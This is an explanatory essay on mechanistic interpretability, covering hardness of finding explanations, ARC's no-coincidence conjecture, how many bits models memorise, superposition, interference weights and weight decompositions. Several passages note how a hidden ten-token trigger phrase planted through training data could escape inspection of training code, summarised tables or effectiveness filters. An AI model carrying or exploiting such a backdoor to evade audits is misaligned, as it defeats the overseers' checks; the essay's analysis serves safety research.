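A majority vote among five voters shows why. Suppose all five vote yes. Any three of those votes guarantee the result, so there are ten smallest explanations for this outcome. With n variables there can be about 2ⁿ/√n of them, and an algorithm may have to search through many candidates. But only the full set of five voters determines the result in every election. Bassan and colleagues prove that the minimal globally sufficient set is unique for any non-constant function. An algorithm can find it by considering each variable in turn and dropping it if the rest are still sufficient, which takes one call to a verification tool per variable. The global answer is easier to find partly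 because it is less informative, listing every variable that ever matters but not when each one matters.

Necessity works the other way round. Flipping a variable and running the network again shows whether that variable is necessary for one prediction. Showing that it is necessary for every prediction requires checking all the inputs, at least in the worst case.

Bassan and colleagues also found a global question that is hard to answer even for a perceptron, which compares a single weighted sum with a threshold. Checking sufficiency for one input is easy, because the analyst can set each free variable to the value that most favours the opposite prediction. Checking it for all inputs is coNP-complete. The proof encodes the subset-sum problem, which is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. Fast methods exist for that problem when the numbers are small, so the difficulty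 arises only when the weights have many digits.

Circuit discovery, the search for a small set of network parts that carries out some behaviour, has a similar structure. A network with N parts has 2ᴺ subsets, and checking even one subset against every input is a verification problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham found many versions of this task intractable. These results apply to methods that must always find the best circuit. A method may still find useful circuits in particular networks, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an automated search with provable guarantees.

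### Trained networks and the no-coincidence conjecture

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to analyse, since nobody chose its weights to encode a 3-SAT problem. Verification tools provide some evidence for this. A simple verifier may have to try every pattern of on and off neurons, whereas the Reluplex algorithm delays splitting into cases for as long as it can. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Reluplex can still take exponential time in the worst case but has been promising in practice. Katz and colleagues used it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu, whose networks were ten times larger than earlier methods could handle, though still tiny compared with a language model.

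More generally, ARC's researchers are optimistic because they think that when a network does something very unlikely to happen by chance, such as predicting text well, some structure in the weights must explain it. They take this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always happen for a reason. For instance, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

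ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone. Such a circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

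- for every circuit C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice plays the part of an explanation, and V checks it. Property P counts as an outrageous coincidence because of the following calculation. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random permutation, each would have a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

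    (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 20, this probability is roughly 1 in 10^455,000. At the size ARC suggests, 400 layers of 20 gates, there are at most about 10^70,000 circuits, so none should have the property by chance. Some do have it for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and a short piece of advice can state this.

The figure of 99 per cent is essential. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists, and ARC's researchers too, think is false. This follows by a reduction from satisfiability. Given any circuit D with n inputs, we can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input (x, y, z) unchanged when D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z when D(x) = 0. This circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. But to reject 99 per cent of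 random circuits, V only has to detect that they show no relevant structure, and it can wrongly accept some others. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent, and V may accept all such circuits, including those without property P.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers report that small random circuits with property P had very obvious structure that explained the property. They do not know whether this holds for larger circuits. They also proved a similar principle for graphs with unexpectedly many triangles, and colleagues extended it to polygons and to permanents, a quantity computed from a matrix, but ARC's researchers considered these settings too simple to be informative. Beyond that, they rely mostly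 on Gowers's intuition.

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the same discussion. One critic points to Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and argues that most facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the programs. ARC's researchers reply that the advice need not be a proof, and that they chose a property too improbable to occur by accident. This answers the point about proofs, but it assumes that circuits without visible structure behave like random permutations. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting any of those would count against the original. ARC expects that, if the conjecture is true, it can be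 neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

A trained network also differs from a reversible circuit because much of its success may come from facts it has learned. ARC's researchers accept that an explanation of a language model's low loss would have to include regularities such as "Obama" following "Barack". A complete explanation could therefore be very long and still satisfy the conjecture, which requires only that the explanation's length be at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.

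Even a short explanation may be hard to find, just as a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle can be hard to find even though it is easy to check. ARC conceded in an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, that it had no simple intuitive reason to think finding explanations is feasible. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it. To get around this, ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, because the finished weights alone may not be enough.

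## Is there a description of a trained network shorter than its weights?

A network's weights describe it completely, but nobody can take in 70 billion numbers, and nobody has organised them the way programmers organise the code of an operating system. A reader needs a description that is much shorter or much better organised.

Description length is the number of bits a description takes up. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

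Different weights can compute the same function, so the exact weights usually matter less than the function. The question is then how short a program can be and still give the same output as the network on every input.

### Why nobody can compute the shortest description

No algorithm can find, for every network, the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. Suppose one could. We could then write a program that goes through all networks in order of size, stops at the first one whose shortest equivalent program is longer than a million bits, and runs that network on the program's input. Such a network must exist, because networks can compute infinitely many functions and there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. But our program computes the same function as the network and is far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. If the algorithm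 itself is longer than that, a higher threshold gives the same result.

Compression therefore gives an upper limit on the length of a network's shortest description, but usually not a lower one. Compressing a network to a gigabyte shows that a gigabyte is enough to describe it, but a shorter description may still exist.

Narrower versions of the problem are easier. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studied networks with one layer of tanh units (tanh is a smooth, S-shaped nonlinearity) and measured size by counting units. Two units with the same incoming weights can merge into one:

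    2 tanh(x + 1) + 3 tanh(x + 1) = 5 tanh(x + 1)

A fast algorithm finds the smallest network that computes exactly the same function by merging duplicate units and deleting units that contribute nothing or only a constant. But exact duplicates are rare, so in practice it matters more whether a network is close to a smaller one. Farrugia-Roberts proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing each weight by at most a given small amount could make a network equivalent to one with no more than a given number of units.

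### The training recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the compact, intelligible description of a network is the architecture, objective and learning rule its engineers start from. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. People understand the code and can teach it to students, but nobody understands the weights nearly as well.

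Lillicrap and Kording expected trained networks to remain hard to describe compactly, because a capable network has to reflect a complicated world. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a similarly compact way to evaluate a position in Go, although people have long tried to write one down in instruction books. Much everyday knowledge is also arbitrary. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general rule yields these facts, so a network that uses them must store them. Lillicrap and Kording accepted, however, that somebody might eventually find an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly.

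A network's training recipe is short, but nobody can tell from it what the network will do, just as nobody can tell from nanoGPT's 300 lines whether a model can produce French. Adding the data and the random starting weights would determine the network exactly but make the description enormous. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset "undeniably non-compact". In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Anyone trying to predict this model's behaviour from its recipe would have to repeat the training, and would then have the same weights to read.

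Lillicrap and Kording also value the recipe because people who know it can alter it to build other networks. This makes it the better description for an engineer planning the next model, but it is little use to someone deciding whether to trust an existing one. If something in the training data makes a model misbehave whenever a particular ten-token phrase appears in its input, the code that trained it looks exactly like the code for a harmless model.

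### Complete access to a microprocessor

Having every detail of a system does not guarantee finding a short description of it, even when one exists. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this with the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, which they analysed with standard methods from neuroscience.

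In one experiment they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A further 186 were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need, so it would be misleading to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

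Other methods were also misleading. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen, but those transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity did reveal the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed how the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

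Electrical engineering students learn a compact account of such a chip, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form an arithmetic unit that works on the contents of registers. The methods missed this intelligible description despite perfect data. This is a warning for interpretability researchers, who also remove parts of a network and look for inputs that activate a neuron. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had controlled which instructions the processor was running during each experiment, or known to look for adders. Researchers can choose a neural network's inputs freely, but they often don't know which algorithms to look for.

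The comparison is limited because the rules of Donkey Kong are in the game's program and not in the processor's wiring, so even a perfect description of the chip would leave them out. A neural network's parameters correspond to the program, and they may contain much arbitrary detail that the chip does not.

### How many bits a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured how much arbitrary detail fits into a language model. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A random choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits, so each sequence contains 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. A model that has memorised a sequence predicts it well, which allows a compression program to encode it in fewer bits. The amount memorised is therefore:

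    bits memorised = bits in the random data
                     − bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions

As the researchers added data, this quantity rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, or about 3.1 megabytes, equivalent to some 35,700 of the random sequences. Its weights take up 13.7 megabytes at 16 bits each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes, although this is a large extrapolation from experiments on models of up to 20 million parameters.

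The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it memorises. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of weights added to an existing model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels.

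These are capacities, and a model that learns from ordinary text also uses its parameters for grammar and reasoning. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) put 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity to many real models. Larger models answered more of them correctly, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, small new models now match much larger old ones. This suggests that engineers have found ways to fit skills, but not facts, into fewer parameters. The year an institution was founded, for example, can't be worked out by reasoning, and if it might be any of about 500 years, it takes about 9 bits to store. A complete description of a model must therefore be at least as long as the arbitrary facts stored in it.

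### Why a compressed file need not be readable

Weight files contain a lot of redundancy. Engineers shorten them by deleting weights that contribute little (pruning) and by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation). In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) note that the best quantisation methods need 4 bits or fewer per parameter, instead of 16 or 32, with only a minor loss in performance. Similarly, when Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of their weights from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

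But a compressed model with an average score similar to the original's may store far fewer facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements, storing the weights as 4-bit integers cut the capacity for facts from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained small models in which most weights could take only three values. At 25 million parameters, the restricted model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 1.58 times that of an ordinary model, but it kept only 9 per cent of the ordinary model's capacity for facts. Much of this loss came from unstable training, and a different learning-rate schedule increased capacity 2.7 times.

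Qiu and colleagues obtained shorter descriptions by encoding the training process instead of the weights. A "student" model generates candidate batches of training data from random numbers that anybody can reproduce. A "teacher" model selects one, the student learns from it, and the code records only which candidate the teacher selected. Over the whole of training, the cost is roughly

    code length ≈ sum over steps of KL(teacher ‖ student)

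where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's. Qiu and colleagues calculated that this takes about 1 bit per parameter for language models whose size and training data make efficient use of computing power. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had shorter codes. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how complicated a network's behaviour is.

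Nobody could understand a network by reading such a code, because it is a list of selections that have no meaning until a computer replays the training and recovers the student's weights. Good compression generally makes a file harder to read because it removes the repetition and regularity that help a reader. A zipped novel, for instance, looks like random bytes.

The compressed descriptions are also still very long. Quantised to 1 bit per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would still take up a gigabyte and have 8 billion weights to explain. A more readable description may be longer than the original. Rewriting a small language model as virtual weights, which are the direct effects of one interpretable unit on another, makes it about a hundred times longer.

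### Facts and algorithms

In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. The team traced this ability to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, which reliably convert the tokens of an athlete's name into a sport. But the team could not work out how the neurons do this. The facts themselves take up little space, because with three sports to choose from, 1,500 answers need at most 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,400 bits, or 300 bytes, plus the names.

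The team argued that pure memorisation may have no meaningful intermediate steps to find. A network that classifies images can detect edges first, because edges help it recognise many different things. But no comparable property shared by many athletes' names determines their sports. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and describing it would require listing its output for every name. A full explanation of the mechanism would then be no simpler than a table of names and sports.

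This argument applies fully only to an ideal case. Google DeepMind's researchers point out that many tasks combine rules with exceptions. Most English nouns form their plural with "s", but a model has to memorise "children". Some athletes' names also hint at their sport. The team could not rule out every scheme by which the neurons might store the facts, so its failure to find a readable one is only moderate evidence that none exists.

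For many purposes, though, a reader doesn't need to know how a table works inside. Knowing that these layers convert an athlete's name into a sport is enough, and anybody can check the entries by running 1,500 names. An algorithm usually has too many possible inputs to check this way, so a reader has to know its steps.

A useful description of a language model could therefore explain its algorithms step by step and summarise each table by its role. It might be far shorter than the weights, depending on how cleanly the algorithms can be separated from the tables. Li divides a model's parameters into those for facts, procedures and language, but this is a theoretical assumption, and real weights may serve several purposes at once.

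Summarising tables can also hide a single dangerous entry. In the one-layer language model, a ten-token trigger phrase contains 120 bits, at 12 bits per token. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing it would use the capacity of about 33 of the model's 2.9 million parameters. Someone who labelled that part of the network "common phrases" could be right about every other entry and still miss the trigger.

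## Why can the weights not simply be read one by one?

A weight of 0.8 between two neurons means only that the second neuron's input rises by 0.8 when the first neuron's activation rises by 1. To interpret the weight, a reader also has to know what the two neurons represent. Labelling the neurons would be enough if each one responded to a single feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image models do, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated features.

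Suppose a neuron responds to both French text and chemical formulas, and has a large positive weight towards the token "de". The weight makes sense for French, but when the neuron responds to a formula, the same weight raises the score of a useless continuation and other parts of the network have to compensate. Nobody could tell from the weight alone which use it is there for.

### Three features in two dimensions

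The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through a case with three features and only two neurons. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

    w₁ = (1, 0)
    w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
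    w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network multiplies each direction by the value of its feature and adds up the results. The first neuron therefore responds to all three features and the second neuron responds to two of them. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the two stored numbers with that feature's direction. How much the features disturb each other depends on the overlaps, which are the dot products between directions:

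    w₁·w₂ = 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × √3/2 = −1/2
    w₁·w₃ = 1 × (−1/2) + 0 × (−√3/2) = −1/2
    w₂·w₃ = 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2

Each reading is therefore too low by half the value of every other active feature. A ReLU can remove the error when only one feature is active:

| Feature values | Stored numbers | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 3, 0, 0 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2.5, 0.87 | 2.5, −0.5, −2 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
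| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active, the network loses the weaker one. When all three are equally active, the stored numbers are the same as when none is active, so the features cannot be recovered from them. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if the features are sparse (rarely active). If each feature is independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, about 99 per cent of the inputs that activate any of the three activate only one.

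In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were often active, the networks stored only the two most important, at right angles. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, in overlapping directions. The researchers suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks. But real features are often correlated, and experiments in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) suggest that a network can then arrange its features so that some of the overlap helps it recover them.

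Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so rotating them by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron. Researchers therefore look for feature directions instead of labelling neurons, often with the sparse autoencoders and transcoders described earlier.

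### Why good features still have confusing weights

Once researchers have a set of features, they can calculate virtual weights, the direct effects of one feature on another. An earlier feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and a later feature responds to a particular direction in the stream. The virtual weight is the dot product of the two. For whole sets of units, it is an entry in a product of matrices. In the one-layer language model, for example, the direct effect of every token on every output score is

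    (4,096 × 256 embedding matrix) × (256 × 4,096 unembedding matrix)
        = 4,096 × 4,096 table

The table has 16.8 million entries, but the two matrices together have only 2.1 million parameters, so training cannot change one entry without changing others.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes this effect as weight superposition. The three-feature example shows how it works. Suppose that two successive layers both store features along the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, and that the network's task requires only one connection, of strength 1, from feature 1 in the earlier layer to feature 1 in the later one. The simplest weight matrix that does this gives a virtual weight of (wᵢ·w₁)(w₁·wⱼ) from feature i to feature j:

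              to 1     to 2     to 3
    from 1     1      −0.5     −0.5
    from 2    −0.5     0.25     0.25
    from 3    −0.5     0.25     0.25

Eight of the nine virtual weights serve no purpose. Researchers call these interference weights. Someone reading the table might think the network had learned a relationship between features 2 and 3, although nothing in its task connects them.

The intended weight is the largest in this table, but it need not be when thousands of features share the residual stream. Shi and colleagues explain that if d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, counting each pair twice. For 4,096 directions in 256 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore at least 0.06. Suppose a token's vector is the sum of the output directions of 300 likely next tokens, so that each intended weight is about 1. The virtual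 weight towards an unrelated token is then the sum of 300 small overlaps. If their signs are random, the size of this sum is typically about √300 × 0.06, which is also about 1.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) deliberately produced this problem by training a network to carry out a known computation on 128 features using only 16 dimensions. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so a reader can't simply ignore the small ones. Training a simpler toy network twice from different random starting points helped to separate the two kinds, because the real weights were similar both times and the interference weights were not. The researchers called their results very preliminary, but thought interference weights might be "the fundamental bottleneck" to understanding whole models through their circuits.

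Anthropic's researchers had already seen signs of interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models. Turner, Wu and Batson report that many of its virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together. In a separate 18-layer research model, even among the largest millionth of positive weights, a significant proportion went unused in a sample of about 150 million tokens. This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample might have lacked the text in which a weight matters, and a strong negative weight may be why two features never occur together.

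### Measuring 331 million virtual weights

To identify interference weights more directly, Turner, Wu and Batson studied the one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP layer with 1,024 neurons. They replaced the neurons with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, then multiplied out the matrices between every pair of units. The input units are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions in the text, which makes 5,120. There are six families of virtual weights:

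| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output scores | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to output scores | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to output scores, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to features, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, determining where each head attends | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

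The total is 331,350,016, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

The researchers scored these weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

    effectiveness = ½ × E[ Varₚ(a) ]

The list a gives how much the weight adds to each token's score, and p gives the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens. Varₚ(a) is the variance of a, with each token weighted by its probability. Variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. E is the average over about 537 million tokens of training text. The result estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight, in nats (one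 nat is about 1.44 bits).

For a weight w that affects the score of only one token, j, the formula becomes

    effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[ s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ]

where s is the activation of the unit the weight comes from. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it leads to a token that is never plausible in context. For example, a weight towards a token with a probability of 0.2 is 1,600 times as effective as an equally large weight towards a token with a probability of 0.0001.

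Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when the researchers remove a weight. If the loss falls instead, the weight is harmful. For a weight towards token j, the change in loss at each position is

    ln( 1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw)) ) + (sw if j is the actual next token, otherwise 0)

Helpfulness is the more direct test of whether a weight is interference, but measuring it takes little compute only for the three families that lead to output scores. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the researchers needed a lot of text to tell whether it helps on average. They therefore measured helpfulness only for samples of weights.

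### "IN" and "utions"

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output scores leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The last term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always zero for this weight, and the logarithm is negative because the weight is positive, so removing the weight would lower the loss every time "IN" appears. Training did not remove it, presumably because it raises the loss so little. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

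When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top ranks and "E" rose to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other leading tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations. This example is convincing because it involves only tokens, whose meanings are known, so a badly chosen set of features cannot explain the original ranking.

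Large weights are sometimes informative. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to pieces of Chinese characters and the Chinese full stop. Another responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, although some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

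Even weights with real effects can mislead when read separately. A third feature is active mainly on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. Someone who read only the large positive weights could wrongly conclude that the feature detects position. The feature relies on attention to recognise code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens usually stop it from responding to them.

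### How much a filter can remove

Many virtual weights were unnecessary. Turner, Wu and Batson removed the least effective ones first and measured the loss on text they had not used for scoring. The full model's loss was about 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
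| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first gave much worse results than using the effectiveness filter. But making the expanded model as small as the original would require removing 99 per cent of the virtual weights, and the filter could not remove that many without badly damaging the model's predictions.

Even a filter that removed every harmful weight would leave too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive mean helpfulness. Many of these estimates were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but the proportion of clearly helpful weights was still in the tens of per cent. That would leave tens of millions of weights to interpret in a model with only one layer.

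In that count, a barely helpful weight matters as much as an essential one. The researchers estimate that 2.43 per cent of the virtual weights account for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters, but they may be much easier to understand. Reaching 99 per cent would take 13.6 per cent of the weights, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

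Filters can work well in toy models. On the toy problem from Olah and colleagues, a ranking method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) identified interference weights so accurately that removing them lowered the network's loss. But for the language model, Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that no scoring method would do much better than theirs, because so many of the weights are helpful.

Filtering also brings back the dependence on data that reading the weights was meant to avoid, because effectiveness is an average over training text. If a feature responded only to a ten-token trigger phrase absent from that text, every weight leading from it would have zero effectiveness, and the filter would remove those weights first. About 16 million of the virtual weights in this model have zero effectiveness. Some people have also suggested that interference weights contribute to adversarial examples,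 which are inputs altered to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored when checking what a model is trying to do, but they are not fully convinced.

### A better basis

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that progress is more likely to come from a better basis than from a better filter. A basis is the set of units in which a description is written. The same computation can require many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose that each of 100 tokens that end a word makes each of 100 tokens that begin a word more likely. This rule takes 10,000 weights when written in terms of tokens, and all of them are helpful. It takes 201 when written with one feature for "a word has ended" and another for "a word is about to begin": 100 weights into the first feature, one between the features and 100 out of the second.

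The language model's basis could be improved, since several of the transcoder's features are still polysemantic and the attention heads probably are too. The model was also trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling, so a fully trained model might have a different proportion of interference weights.

To get round the problem, researchers have also tried splitting the weight matrices themselves into simpler parts and training networks whose weights are mostly zero. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference weights. Each graph describes how a model processes a single prompt.

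### Whether networks consist of features at all

Researchers who search for a better basis assume that one exists. According to the strong feature hypothesis, every variable in a network's computation corresponds to a direction in its activation space, and each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. If so, a long enough list of features and their connections would describe the network completely.

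*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that all features are directions from the weaker claim that some are. There is plenty of evidence for the weaker claim. For example, researchers have found directions in language models for the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a place. Elhage and colleagues also expected directions on theoretical grounds, because networks consist mostly of linear operations, which can use directions easily.

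But there are counterexamples to the stronger claim. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and several models place numbers on a spiral when adding them. A circle needs two dimensions, and the weights that act on it have to be read together. To move two days forward, for instance, a network could rotate the circle by two sevenths of a turn:

    new x = −0.22 x − 0.97 y
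    new y =  0.97 x − 0.22 y

None of these four weights means "two days later" by itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong version of the claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some features well.

An apparent counterexample can also result from looking for the wrong feature. Researchers trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and used a linear method to predict the colour of each piece from the model's activations. The predictions were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead predicted whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues argue that the weaker claim is hard to refute because a failed search for one feature does not rule out others. Evidence from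 one model may also not apply to another.

Critics of the strong feature hypothesis doubt that every variable has a meaning outside the computation. For example, a counter in a program's loop has a clear role but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. The critics also doubt that everything a system does depends on an explicit representation. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move based on a long search, without representing the reason anywhere. AlphaZero is an imperfect comparison for a language model, because its programmers wrote the search as ordinary code around the neural network, and nobody has shown that a language model's weights contain anything similar.

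A longer list of features may not improve our understanding of a network. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six features describe it. A method allowed more features might instead list all nine combinations, such as "red circle", which would hide that the network treats colour and shape independently.

The dispute matters most to anyone who wants to use a list of features to prove that a model is safe. An auditor can find one dangerous feature as long as that feature is a direction. But the auditor would need something close to the strong hypothesis to conclude that a model has no dangerous behaviour because none of its listed features looks dangerous. Otherwise, the behaviour could come from computation that the list leaves out.

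## Can trained weights be split into parts that each do one job?

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders look for better units among a network's activations. Researchers can also look for them in the weights, by writing each matrix as a sum of simpler matrices. The simplest kind is a rank-one matrix, which acts on an activation vector x like this:

    (u vᵀ) x = (v·x) u

A rank-one piece of a weight matrix measures how far the input x points along an input direction v and outputs that multiple of an output direction u. Anyone who knows what the two directions represent can describe the piece in a sentence, such as "when the text is French, raise the scores of French words".

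### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of this kind:

    W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The input directions are perpendicular, and so are the output directions. Each piece has a singular value σ that gives its strength. The number of pieces, r, is the rank of the matrix, which cannot exceed its number of rows or columns. Standard software can compute all this from the weights alone.

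*From Weights to Concepts* studies the last four layers of a CLIP vision model with 16 attention heads per layer. For each head, the researchers multiplied the two matrices that determine what the head copies, then split the product into 64 pieces, for 4,096 in total. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so they could use an algorithm to approximate each piece's direction as a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors from a large pool. The strongest piece in one head matched "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". In another head, it matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". They also found that fine-tuning mostly changed the strengths of existing directions and did not create new ones.

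These labels may make the directions look tidier than they are, because the algorithm favours phrases that resemble those it has already chosen. The method also relies on CLIP's text encoder for the labels, and it leaves out the matrices that determine which parts of an image each head draws on.

SVD can also pick out useful pieces of language models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes NaNA, which applies SVD to MLP weights and can recover a model's prediction from a small number of pieces. But each piece still connects to almost every input and output dimension.

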